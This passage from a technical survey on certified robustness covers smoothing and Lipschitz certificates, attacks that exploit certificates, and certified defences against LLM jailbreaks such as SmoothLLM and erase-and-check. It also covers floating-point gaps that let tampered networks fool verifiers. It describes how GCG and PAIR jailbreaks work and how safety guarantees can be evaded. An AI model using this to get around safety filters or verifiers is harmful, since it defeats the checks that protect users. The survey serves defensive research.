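The advantage of a Lipschitz certificate is that it is deterministic and needs a single run of the network. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. This objection looks weak. In the example with 90,300 votes, cutting the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius by less than 0.01, with no extra copies. Their complaint about cost is stronger, since Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. (Conformal prediction can make certificates cheaper, but they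 then hold only on average.)

### How much researchers can certify

The standard measure is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies to a distance of at least r. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of photographs, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 32 by 32 pixel images.

| Work | Images | Radius (ℓ2) | Certified accuracy | Accuracy with no attack |
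|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 3.0 | 12% | 44% |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz, 2026 | ImageNet | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz, 2026 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% |

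Hu and colleagues' ImageNet results come from a network with two billion parameters. They are better than those of the earlier Lipschitz networks in the comparison, the best of which reached 14.2% at radius 1.0, but still well below what smoothing reached at that radius in 2019. Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 ImageNet photographs, but the resulting sampling error is a few points, too small to explain the gap. The small radius of 0.14, standard in this line of work, equals a change of 36 levels in one colour value.

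Smoothing has improved too. Its main difficulty is choosing σ, because more noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose σ separately for each image. The original proof assumes a fixed σ, but an attacker's change to the image might now alter it. The paper shows that the proof still holds if σ is constant within the certified region, and uses a second round of smoothing to certify that it is. The error probabilities of the two rounds add up, and the final radius is the smaller of the two rounds' radii. On CIFAR-10, the method's certified accuracy at radius 0.75 was 20% higher, in relative terms, than that of earlier methods that vary the noise. On the much easier task of recognising handwritten digits, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0% certified accuracy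 at radius 1.25.

So in these results, both approaches leave most ImageNet photographs without a correct, certified answer at a radius of 1.0. Each certificate applies to a single image and holds wherever that image came from, but a certified accuracy of 37% carries over to a product only if its users send images like those in the test.

### A stable prediction can be wrong

Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, which researchers can identify because they have the right labels. Those labels aren't available once the classifier is deployed, so wrong predictions can also get a certificate.

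*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) exploits this gap with the Shadow Attack. The attack allows a larger change to the picture than ordinary attacks do, but penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large overall shifts in colour, and different changes to red, green and blue. The change looks like a soft shadow or a patch of light. The attack also searches for a picture whose noisy copies nearly all get the same wrong label. In one example, a picture of a black swan was labelled "hook".

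On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the altered and misclassified images had an average certified radius of 0.65, against 0.47 for natural images, so the wrong answers looked safer than the ordinary ones. The version of the attack that only lightens or darkens pixels succeeded on 98.5% of the images on which the classifier didn't abstain, and a less restricted version succeeded on all of them. The ImageNet results were mixed. The average radii were nearly equal at σ = 0.25 (0.31 for altered images against 0.30 for natural ones), but at σ = 0.5 the altered images had much smaller radii (0.38 against 0.61), although the paper's text says that they were larger on average across the settings. The ImageNet attack tried only ten target classes, which may have limited its success.

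The attack also worked on networks certified by interval bounds. For the smaller CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 8 grey levels per value, about 33% of the altered images got a certificate for a wrong label, while only about 28% of the natural images got one for the correct label.

None of this contradicts the theorems, and Ghiasi and colleagues call the certificates "technically correct". If the original image has a certified radius of 0.47 and the altered one has a radius of 0.65, with a different label, the two certified regions can't overlap, so the images must be at least 1.12 apart. The attacker has made a larger change than the original image's certificate covers. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 5 grey levels is enough to move it that far.

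### Certificates as a map for attackers

An attacker can also use a certificate to rule out places to search. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this to find attacks that change the image less. While the image still has its original label, no point within its certified radius can change that label, so the search skips that region. Once the search reaches a misclassified image, that image's own certificate gives the distance the attacker can move back towards the original while keeping the wrong label.

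They report that, overall, the method found the shortest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks and cut the median length by more than 10%. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the median was 0.83, against 0.92 for projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, and the search took about half a second instead of two. On ImageNet, the median was 1.14, against 2.05 for PGD, but the new attack succeeded on only 63% of images, compared with 82% for PGD. The medians cover only successful attacks, so part of the difference may arise because the methods succeeded on different images.

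The attack never succeeded inside a certified region, so every certificate remained valid. The practical advice is to keep both the certificates and the vote shares private, since anyone who knows σ can calculate the certificates from the vote shares. This helps only against attackers without access to the network. Those with access can add the noise and compute the certificates themselves, and the usual threat model already assumes the attacker has this access.

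### Did certificates ever promise security?

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues conclude from results like these that certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. A certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and both clean and attacked images can have one. They argue that the only reliable, actionable information is the absence of a certificate. They also object that published comparisons include too little information about cost for buyers, and that a radius of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart ordinary images in the buyer's own data are.

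Cohen and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a prediction stays constant within a given radius, but not that it is correct, so a wrong label doesn't contradict the theorem. Their accuracy figures count wrong predictions as failures, but the operator of a deployed system sees the label and radius without knowing the true label. The operator may mistake a large radius for a sign that the label is right. The theorem doesn't prevent this mistake, and the Shadow Attack exploits it.

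But the position paper also goes too far in saying that only a missing certificate is informative. Suppose an operator knows that no attacker can change an image by more than 0.5, and an image arrives with a certified radius of 0.64. The original is within 0.5 of the image that arrived, so the model must give both the same label. The operator still can't tell whether there was an attack, but knows that any attack didn't change the label. Cullen and colleagues grant that the prediction stays constant when the attacker has a known limit. The remaining dispute is whether anyone can know the limit. An upload form, for example, accepts any picture, including one changed by more than 0.5.

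They also accept the reply that partial protection is better than none, but still worry that deployers will be overconfident. That worry is a prediction about how people behave, and they call for research into how users understand these claims. More practically, they suggest choosing a threat model that suits the application rather than the distance for which the proof is easiest.

Smoothing is fairly easy to adapt to a new application because it ignores the model's architecture. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that answer questions about an image. The method adds noise to the image, has another language model judge each answer harmful or harmless, and counts the verdicts. The proof allows for a judge that errs less than half the time, but it assumes that the judge is as likely to misjudge a harmful answer as a harmless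 one. Suppose instead that the judge never flags a harmless answer but passes 40% of harmful ones. If 55% of the answers are harmful, 67% of the verdicts will still be "harmless", and the system will certify that verdict as stable. The certificate also covers only changes to the image, not changes to the text of the question.

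## What does a certificate against jailbreaks assume?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Some attackers add a string of near-gibberish characters, found by a search program, to a request the model would decline. Others wrap the request in fluent, ordinary language. Image certificates rely on a distance between images, so a similar certificate for text needs a distance between texts.

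### Distance between texts

The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is a mathematical distance between texts. It is the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. It describes typing errors well, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) treats it as a sound basis for Lipschitz certificates on text. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) gives the first deterministic certificates of this kind for convolutional classifiers, which are networks that sort texts into categories rather than write answers.

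But edit distance is a poor guide to meaning. Changing one letter turns "the reactor is now safe" into "the reactor is not safe". "How do I reset my password?" and "I can't get into my account any more" ask for much the same help in almost entirely different words. The texts close to a harmful request therefore include harmless ones and leave out most paraphrases of it. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) call it an open problem to define a neighbourhood of texts that is both meaningful and practical to compute with.

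The attacker's motive is different too. Someone who alters an image usually wants people not to notice, which is a reason to consider only small changes. A jailbreaker is often the user, who has nobody to hide the change from. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) that the added text can be longer than the request.

### Voting over damaged copies

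Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomized smoothing to jailbreaks. Their defence works with any language model:

1. It makes N copies of the prompt and replaces a share q of the characters in each with random ones.
2. It runs the model on every copy, and a judge, usually another program, decides whether each answer is a jailbreak.
3. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, it returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the others, so a tie counts as a success for the defence.

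The idea came from a weakness in GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for a suffix to add to a request. These suffixes often stop working after a few random changes. With more than six copies, the defence cut GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2, two open models from 2023.

If each copy independently resists the attack with probability α, the defence holds with probability

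Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ,

summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N, where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the sum is about 99.4%. At α = 0.5 it is about 62%, and it exceeds one half only because ties count for the defence. At α = 0.3 it falls to 15%, so the vote does worse than a single copy would.

The certificate therefore depends on α. Cohen and colleagues could measure the vote on the given picture, and their proof works because the noisy copies of the original picture overlap with those of the altered one. But replacing characters never changes a prompt's length, so no damaged copy of a bare request is also a damaged copy of the request plus a suffix. How the model treats copies of the bare request implies nothing about how it treats copies with the suffix, so Robey and colleagues have to get α from another source.

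### The k-unstable assumption

They get it by assuming that the attack's suffix is *k-unstable* for the given model, meaning that the jailbreak fails exactly when k or more of the suffix's characters change. Under this assumption, α is the probability that the random replacements change at least k characters of the suffix.

Suppose the prompt has m characters, s of them in the suffix, and the defence replaces M of the m. The probability that exactly i replacements land in the suffix is

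C(s, i) C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M).

Adding this up over all i from k upwards gives α, apart from a small correction for replacements that happen to pick the same character again. The successful attacks on Llama 2 had an average of 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. If q is 10%, the defence replaces 16 characters, of which about nine land in the suffix. With an alphabet of 100 characters and ten copies, the formula gives:

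| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | Chance that one copy resists (α) | Chance that the defence holds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.39 | 34% |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.1% |

If an attack can survive two more changes, the guarantee falls from 99% to 34%. The defender can't determine k from an incoming prompt, because k also depends on the model. The same suffix may stop working after fewer changes on one model than on another. The software runs with any model, but its certificate depends on how the particular model responds to the particular attack, which is the kind of condition that smoothing removed for images.

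Robey and colleagues call the assumption "simplifying" and use it to choose N and q. They also report a case that breaks it. When the defence replaced 20% of the characters, models often answered that the prompt was a string of unrelated words, and several common judges classify that answer as a jailbreak. These attacks were therefore counted as successful even though many of their characters had been replaced and the answers were harmless. The certificate defines a jailbreak by the judge's verdicts, so errors in those verdicts can make the certificate wrong too.

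### From a threshold to a curve

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks fail at a threshold. They generated attacks from 500 harmful requests using GCG and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rephrasing the request. They then changed characters in the attacks and counted how many still worked on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna.

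The success rate never dropped abruptly to zero. After i changes it was close to

a·e^(−bi) + c.

For GCG on Llama 2 with randomly replaced characters, the fit was a = 0.292, b = 0.376 and c = 0.013. The fitted success rate is 5.8% after five changes, 4.4% after six and 2.0% after ten, and it never falls below 1.3%. The curve has this shape if an attack depends on a few critical characters and each change has the same chance, here about 31%, of hitting one. PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly and levelled off higher, because its attacks depend more on meaning than on exact spelling.

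Their replacement assumption allows for this. A suffix is *(k, ε)-unstable* if, once at least k of its characters have changed, the attack still works with probability at most ε. The bound becomes

α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k replacements land in the suffix).

This counts every copy with fewer than k changes as a failure of the defence. A tighter version uses the fitted curve to estimate how many of those copies still resist the jailbreak.

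In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants the defence to hold at least 95% of the time and sets ε at 0.05. The curve gives k = 6. For a prompt of 240 characters with a suffix of 100, the defence replaces 24 characters, and at least six land in the suffix 97% of the time, so α is at least 0.92. They suggest ten copies, for which the formula gives 99.997%, but two copies would meet the 95% target with 99.4%.

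These figures are better than the data can support, because the curve is an average over many attacks and the certificate applies to a single attack. Suppose that after six changes, 95% of suffixes always fail and 5% always work. The average success rate is still 5%, but when a suffix always works, all ten copies produce a jailbreak and voting doesn't help. The defence would hold against about 95% of attacks, not 99.997%, and an attacker who tries several suffixes can keep one that always works. The theorem is still true, since such a suffix isn't (6, 0.05)-unstable, but an average curve can't show which suffixes are.

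The organisation can't choose ε freely either. When the defence replaces a continuous patch of characters instead of scattered ones, the fitted success rate levels off at 4.3% and needs 28 changes to fall below 5%. The patch in the worked case is 24 characters long, so no value of k meets the target.

### Can a fitted curve cover new attacks?

Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that a, b and c are specific to each pairing of model and attack, so a user who has fitted the curve to GCG would have to fit it again for a new threat. They also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. An adaptive attacker could search for suffixes that still work after random changes. Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive version of GCG and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. That is evidence about only one search method, whereas an image certificate covers every attack within its radius.

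Fluent jailbreaks are a harder case because they may have no fragile part. If an attack works through the meaning of the whole prompt, and breaking it takes more changes than the defence makes, α in the original formula is zero. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, call the certificate "silent" in such cases. They tested 100 publicly circulating jailbreaks of this kind against six defences on open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. In one of their case studies, random character changes made the attacks more successful. For a given kind of attack, the choice of model affected safety more than the choice of defence.

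None of the attackers in this audit had adapted to the defences. The assumption failed against prompts that anyone could find.

### Limiting the edit instead

Other certificates assume limits on what the attacker can do to the text, rather than making a claim about how fragile an attack is. In Kumar and colleagues' erase-and-check method, a safety filter checks the prompt, then the prompt without its last token (a word or piece of a word), then without its last two, and so on up to the last d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the prompt.

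If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the system rejects the prompt whenever the filter would have flagged that request on its own. This short proof holds for any language model behind the filter and any method of producing the suffix.

The guarantee therefore covers only the harmful requests that the filter catches. With Llama 2 as the filter, it covers 92% of 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts. A small trained classifier caught all 120 of its test requests, but by the zero-failure arithmetic it could still miss 2.5% of similar ones. Both results are averages over that collection, and an attacker can pick a request that the filter misses. Kumar and colleagues also tested harmless prompts, to rule out a filter that flags everything. With up to 20 tokens erased, the two filters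 let through 97% and 98% of them.

The certificate also assumes that the attacker leaves the original request intact. If the added tokens can be anywhere, the system has to try every combination of deletions, and the small classifier took 28 seconds per prompt to cover six scattered tokens. If the attacker rewords the request, erasing tokens may not recover the original. In Pratap and colleagues' tests on fluent jailbreaks, erasing more tokens did not change the attacks' success rate.

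Smoothing can also certify against edits if the noise deletes characters. Suppose a classifier votes over copies of a request, each made by deleting every character independently with probability 0.9, and 95% of the votes are "harmful". If an attacker inserts r characters, a fraction 0.9ʳ of the copies lose all of them, and those copies are distributed just like copies of the original. At least 0.95 × 0.9ʳ of the votes are therefore still "harmful", which is a majority for up to six insertions.

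The same reasoning covers 21 deletions but only five replacements, because a replacement removes one character and adds another. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also finds that replacements are the worst case for an edit-distance certificate. Unlike SmoothLLM's certificate, this one holds for any classifier, but an allowance of five or six characters is small compared with the average GCG suffix of 95 characters.

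### Conversations, regions and single prompts

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) extend certificates to whole conversations in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. If a model stays safe with probability at least p in each turn, whatever the attacker does within a set limit, it stays safe for k turns with probability at least pᵏ. With p = 0.95, that guaranteed minimum is 60% after ten turns and 36% after twenty. The limit in their experiments is five character edits, and they say the formal guarantee doesn't cover attacks that work through meaning.

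They propose to improve the bound to βᵏ, where β is the worst-case probability that the conversation stays safe and also keeps most of its distance from unsafe states. But β can't be larger than p, because the event β describes includes staying safe, so their example with β = 0.98 and p = 0.9 is impossible under their definitions. In the experiments they estimate β by sampling, which can't establish a worst case.

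Kezins and colleagues study guardrail classifiers, which screen prompts for a larger system. They avoid having to measure distance between texts by working with the classifier's internal activity. They record this activity on 10,000 known toxic texts, draw a box around the resulting points, and check whether the classifier flags every point in the box. The classifier's last step is a weighted sum, so they only need to check the corner it is least likely to flag.

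All three classifiers they trained failed this check. The failure may be less alarming than it sounds, since the worst corner needn't match any real text, and they can't convert it back into text. A pass would also have meant little for the largest classifier, built on Llama 3.1, because a single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts in a held-out test.

Proving a model unsafe is easier than proving it safe, because one harmful answer is enough. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, fix one prompt and search the tree of possible answers for harmful ones. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, so multiplying these probabilities along a branch gives the exact probability of that answer. The total probability of the harmful answers found so far can't exceed the true probability of harm, however many the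 search missed. This bound assumes that harm is judged correctly but assumes nothing about the attacker. It applies only to the chosen prompt.

*BEAVER* (2025) extends this kind of result to a distribution of prompts. It draws 300 prompts for each task and counts as risky only those it can prove are risky. For each of five open models, it finds with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in its privacy distribution are risky. That percentage applies to real attacks only if the distribution resembles them, but the prompts *BEAVER* has proved risky remain risky under any distribution.

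## Is the network that was verified the network that runs?

The token probabilities that Nazeri and colleagues multiply come from a program running on one machine, and another machine may compute slightly different ones. Certificates calculated from a network's weights have a similar problem. Most verifiers, the programs that produce these certificates, calculate as if the network used exact numbers, but deployed networks round after almost every step. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues call this difference the implementation gap in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025).

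### Why the order of additions matters

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. The 64-bit format keeps 53, so just above 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives a number halfway between two representable ones, and the computer normally rounds it back to 2⁵³. The order of the steps then changes the answer:

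(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

The exact answer is 1. The 32-bit format has the same problem at 2²⁴, so computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0 in 32 bits and 1 in 64 bits.

A neuron often adds up hundreds or thousands of products. Graphics processors (GPUs) split such sums into parts and add the parts in parallel. The split can depend on the chip, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once. The resulting differences in the total are normally tiny.

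### Two kinds of soundness

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, which requires the property to be true of the exact network, from practical soundness, which requires it to be true of the network as it runs. They prove that a theoretically sound verifier can be practically unsound.

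Their proofs concern interval bounds, the ranges that some verifiers pass from layer to layer. A careful verifier rounds the bottom of each range down and the top up, so the range contains the exact answer. It also contains the deployed network's answer if that network adds in the same order as the verifier. If the order can vary, the deployed answer may fall outside the range. Suppose the verifier adds 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ from left to right. Every step is exact, so its range is the single number 2⁵³ + 2. A machine that starts with 2⁵³ and adds each 1 separately loses both to rounding and gets 2⁵³. More elaborate methods that slightly widen the ranges also fail on a similar example.

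A verifier could instead search for the order that gives the lowest result, and its lower bound would then hold for every order. But simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first don't always produce that order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general, which would mean no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

### A network that fails on some machines

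To test verifiers, researchers altered a network that recognises handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection so that its behaviour depends on the computing environment. One version labels 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Three others behave differently depending on the order in which numbers are added. One of these, running on a GPU with the PyTorch library, scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

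They then ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the first 100 test images. In the table, "caught" means the verifier certified none of the images.

| Verifier | Its own arithmetic | Version that reacts to precision | Order, easiest | Order, harder | Order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | 64-bit, CPU | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| MN-BaB | 64-bit, GPU | missed | caught | missed | missed |
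| β-CROWN BaB | 32-bit, CPU; 64-bit, CPU and GPU | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| GCP-CROWN | 64-bit, CPU | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly | 64-bit, CPU | missed | caught | caught | missed |
| DeepZ, RefineZono | 64-bit, CPU | missed | caught | caught | missed |

None of the verifiers was sound in practice. When they missed an alteration, they certified 94 to 97 of the 100 images, about as many as for the original network.

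The precision results are the most damaging. Nine of the ten configurations worked in 64 bits and certified a network that gets almost everything wrong in 32 bits, PyTorch's usual format. The last column is weaker evidence because none of the eight environments tested triggered the hardest version. Failing to catch that version matters only if nobody knows which orders the deployed machine will use. MIPVerify and MN-BaB caught the easiest version by luck, because the machines running them triggered the bad behaviour.

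This kind of attack requires a malicious supplier or someone who has tampered with the weights, and the attacker must know something about where the network will run. Szász and colleagues say their alterations are easy to spot on inspection, but suggest that an attacker could make them less obvious.

### How large is the gap without a malicious supplier?

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the gap with and without tampering. The certifier in these tests computed in exact fractions, so all the rounding came from the network. Murray found false certificates for three normally trained image classifiers, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no certified test image with a differently classified image within the radius.

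Murray then altered the weights, which lowered each network's accuracy by less than two percentage points. At the usual radii, the same search now refuted 24 certificates (0.25% of those issued) for MNIST, 204 (2.5%) for the clothing pictures in Fashion MNIST, and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10. The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples. The certifier could not distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones because they differed only in their rounding errors.

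An attacker who controls only the input can also exploit rounding. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) darkened test images until MIPVerify could only just certify them, then looked for a misclassified image within the certified range. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, including some on each of the five implementations they tried. MIPVerify is designed to find the exact limit of the safe region, so it leaves no margin for rounding error. The Lipschitz certifier that Murray tested usually stops well short of the limit. An attacker can choose an image very close to the limit, where an ordinary photograph is unlikely to fall by chance.

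### Rounding inside the certificate

The certifier's arithmetic can also go wrong. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that rounding can make a computed radius slightly larger than the true one. They found attacks inside the computed radius for up to 15% of images on an unmodified MNIST network. The attacks' lengths were also measured with rounding for that figure, and a stricter measurement gave lower but still positive rates. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius doesn't always fix this, because the error depends on the data and the model, and some attacks still worked after a reduction of 0.1. They propose interval arithmetic, which always rounds the radius down.

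Randomized smoothing's guarantee can fail because of rounding in the noisy inputs. Rounding inside the classifier is harmless, since Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers any function. But the proof needs the noisy copies of two nearby images to overlap, and in floating point, the last digits of a noisy pixel can reveal which value the noise was added to. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, wrote a one-line classifier that checks those digits. Smoothing certified it to a radius of 1.26, although the smoothed classifier's prediction changes at a point only 0.8 away. They also give a corrected procedure that adds almost no overhead for images and assumes only a source of fair coin flips. For the ordinary classifiers they tested, the corrected certificates were very similar to the originals.

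### Ordinary changes after certification

Operators often change a network after someone has certified it, commonly by quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. A certificate calculated from the old weights does not cover the new ones. The smoothing theorem still applies to the quantised network, but the operator has to run the vote again.

For large language models, most of the evidence concerns behaviour rather than certificates. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested eleven models while reducing the precision of the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. Safety collapsed abruptly, at 6 bits for Qwen but only at 2 bits for Gemma. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, did not reveal the collapse. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes had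 the opposite effect and made models refuse more. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites an experiment in which quantised models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that developers had made them forget.

Batching, or processing several users' requests together, can change an answer without any change to the model. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) identifies batch size as the source of varying results on a single GPU, because the other prompts in the batch can change the order of operations. If two possible next tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then differs too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always selecting the most probable token. Answers to the same question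 differed in length by up to 9,000 tokens. Using 32-bit arithmetic reduced the variation considerably.

These differences rarely affect refusals. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) estimates, after human review of the apparent changes, that batching changes refusal behaviour at a rate of about 0.16%. That is still higher than the 0.1% failure rate that 3,000 trials without a failure can rule out. If most of the changes made the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, a test at one batch size could support a bound that is false at another.

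A new system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, changes the model's input but not its weights. Nazeri and colleagues' bound covers one complete prompt, so it no longer applies after any edit to the instructions. Kumar and colleagues' erase-and-check certificate still holds if the filter is unchanged and still receives only the user's text. In Wan and colleagues' design, adding a tool could give the generator a way around the gate. Even a tool that goes through the gate may allow new kinds of action, and someone would have to establish the gate's error rate again for those.

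### Fixing the environment

Szász and colleagues point out that interval bounds are sound in practice if the environment is deterministic and the verifier uses the same order of additions, precision and rounding. The operator then has to fix the chip, library version and batch size, and verify again after any update that changes the arithmetic. *A Paired Testing Protocol* similarly recommends testing refusals on the exact setup that will serve users. In its experiments, the changes in refusals disappeared with routines that give the same result at every batch size. *TAO* (2025) notes that eliminating such variation slows computation and takes engineering work. It proposes accepting any result within a rounding tolerance and tracing disputes to a single operation. This can expose a supplier who runs a different computation, but presumably not a network like those of Szász and colleagues, where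 each operation rounds normally.

Murray's alternative is to allow for the worst rounding instead of fixing the order. A Lipschitz certifier normally checks that the gap between the top score and every other score is larger than Lε, where ε is the radius and L limits how fast the gap can change. Murray requires

gap > Lε + E₁ + E₂,

where E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the gap at the original image and E₂ bounds it at any image within the radius. The proof goes from the computed gap at the original image to the exact one, losing at most E₁. It then moves to the other image in exact arithmetic, losing at most Lε, and returns to the computed gap there, losing at most E₂.

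The rounding bounds hold for every order of addition, so the certifier doesn't have to search for the worst one, a task that Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard. The operator still has to know the number format, and the method doesn't yet cover many specialised GPU routines. The method certified no images for the altered networks at the usual radii. The share of test images it certified fell only from 95.7% to 95.5% for MNIST, but from 46.1% to 18.9% for CIFAR-10. Extra measurements in 64-bit arithmetic raised the CIFAR-10 share to 33.0%. The method certified no images in 16-bit arithmetic.

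Verifying the program's code directly is harder still. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 examples, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. One of the examples is the function x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases in exact arithmetic as x rises, but in 32-bit floating point it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.9374999 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

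### Listing what remains trusted

Even a verified computation depends on components that nobody has verified. A computer checked Murray's theory, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python, which Murray audited and compared with a verified program. Murray also had to test whether the machine rounded as the theory assumes. He avoided the TensorFlow library because its 32-bit arithmetic replaces extremely small numbers with zero. *TorchLean* (2026) defines 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit in the proof language Lean, because Lean's proof checker can't be used to reason about the computer's built-in floating-point numbers. Anyone who uses the faster built-in arithmetic has to trust that it matches the definition.

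The trust-boundary design in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) leaves the language model unverified and uses Lean to check the structured computations around it. Each certificate lists its assumptions as part of the guarantee, in four tiers: the proof checker's basic axioms, mathematical facts not yet proved in Lean, cryptographic assumptions, and judgements by people or machine-learning models. Five assumptions in the last tier are permanent, including that samples are independent and that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning.

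An operator can reject a certificate that relies on an assumption they don't accept, but listing every assumption doesn't ensure that the written safety conditions cover every unsafe action. In Koomullil's test of an agent working with files, the checked conditions blocked 67% of the unsafe actions inserted in the experiment, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden commands. The other third got through because the conditions didn't rule them out.

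## What does conformal prediction assume about the data?

Koomullil's certificates always require independent samples. Conformal prediction requires only exchangeable data, which is a weaker condition, and its proof uses that condition in a single line. The stronger guarantees that people often attribute to conformal prediction require more than exchangeability.

### From scores to a prediction set

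Suppose a hospital has a program that predicts how many minutes an operation will take, and wants a range that contains the true duration 90% of the time. The simplest version of the method, split conformal prediction, works like this:

1. The hospital trains the program on some past operations and then freezes it.
2. It chooses a score, a number that is larger the worse an answer fits the prediction. Here the score is the error in minutes, ignoring its sign.
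3. It calculates the score for 99 other past operations, the calibration set.
4. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold, say 25 minutes.
5. For a new operation, the prediction set contains every duration whose score is at most the threshold. If the program predicts 120 minutes, the set runs from 95 to 145.

For a classifier, a common score is one minus the probability the model gives a label. With n calibration cases and a target coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With eight or fewer calibration cases and a 90% target, k is larger than n, so the prediction set has to contain every possible label.

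The proof is about ranks:

1. The hospital fixed the program and the score in advance, so all 100 scores, including the new operation's, come from applying one rule to 100 operations.
2. If the 100 operations are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.
3. The new score is at or below the 90th smallest of the other 99 exactly when its rank among all 100 is 90 or lower.
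4. This happens with probability 90/100.

Only step 2 uses exchangeability. (Tied scores can only raise the coverage.) None of the steps assumes that the program is accurate, although a program with large errors gets wide ranges.

Step 1 does restrict how the program is trained and updated. If the hospital had trained it on the calibration operations, its errors on them would probably be smaller than its errors on new operations, and the threshold would be too low. If the hospital updates the program after calibration, the old and new scores are calculated using different rules. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe full conformal prediction, which uses every example for both training and calibration. It retrains the model for each candidate answer, and the training must not depend on the order of the examples.

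### One calibration set can be unlucky

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new operations. A hospital calibrates once and may use the same threshold for months, so it wants to know the coverage of that particular threshold.

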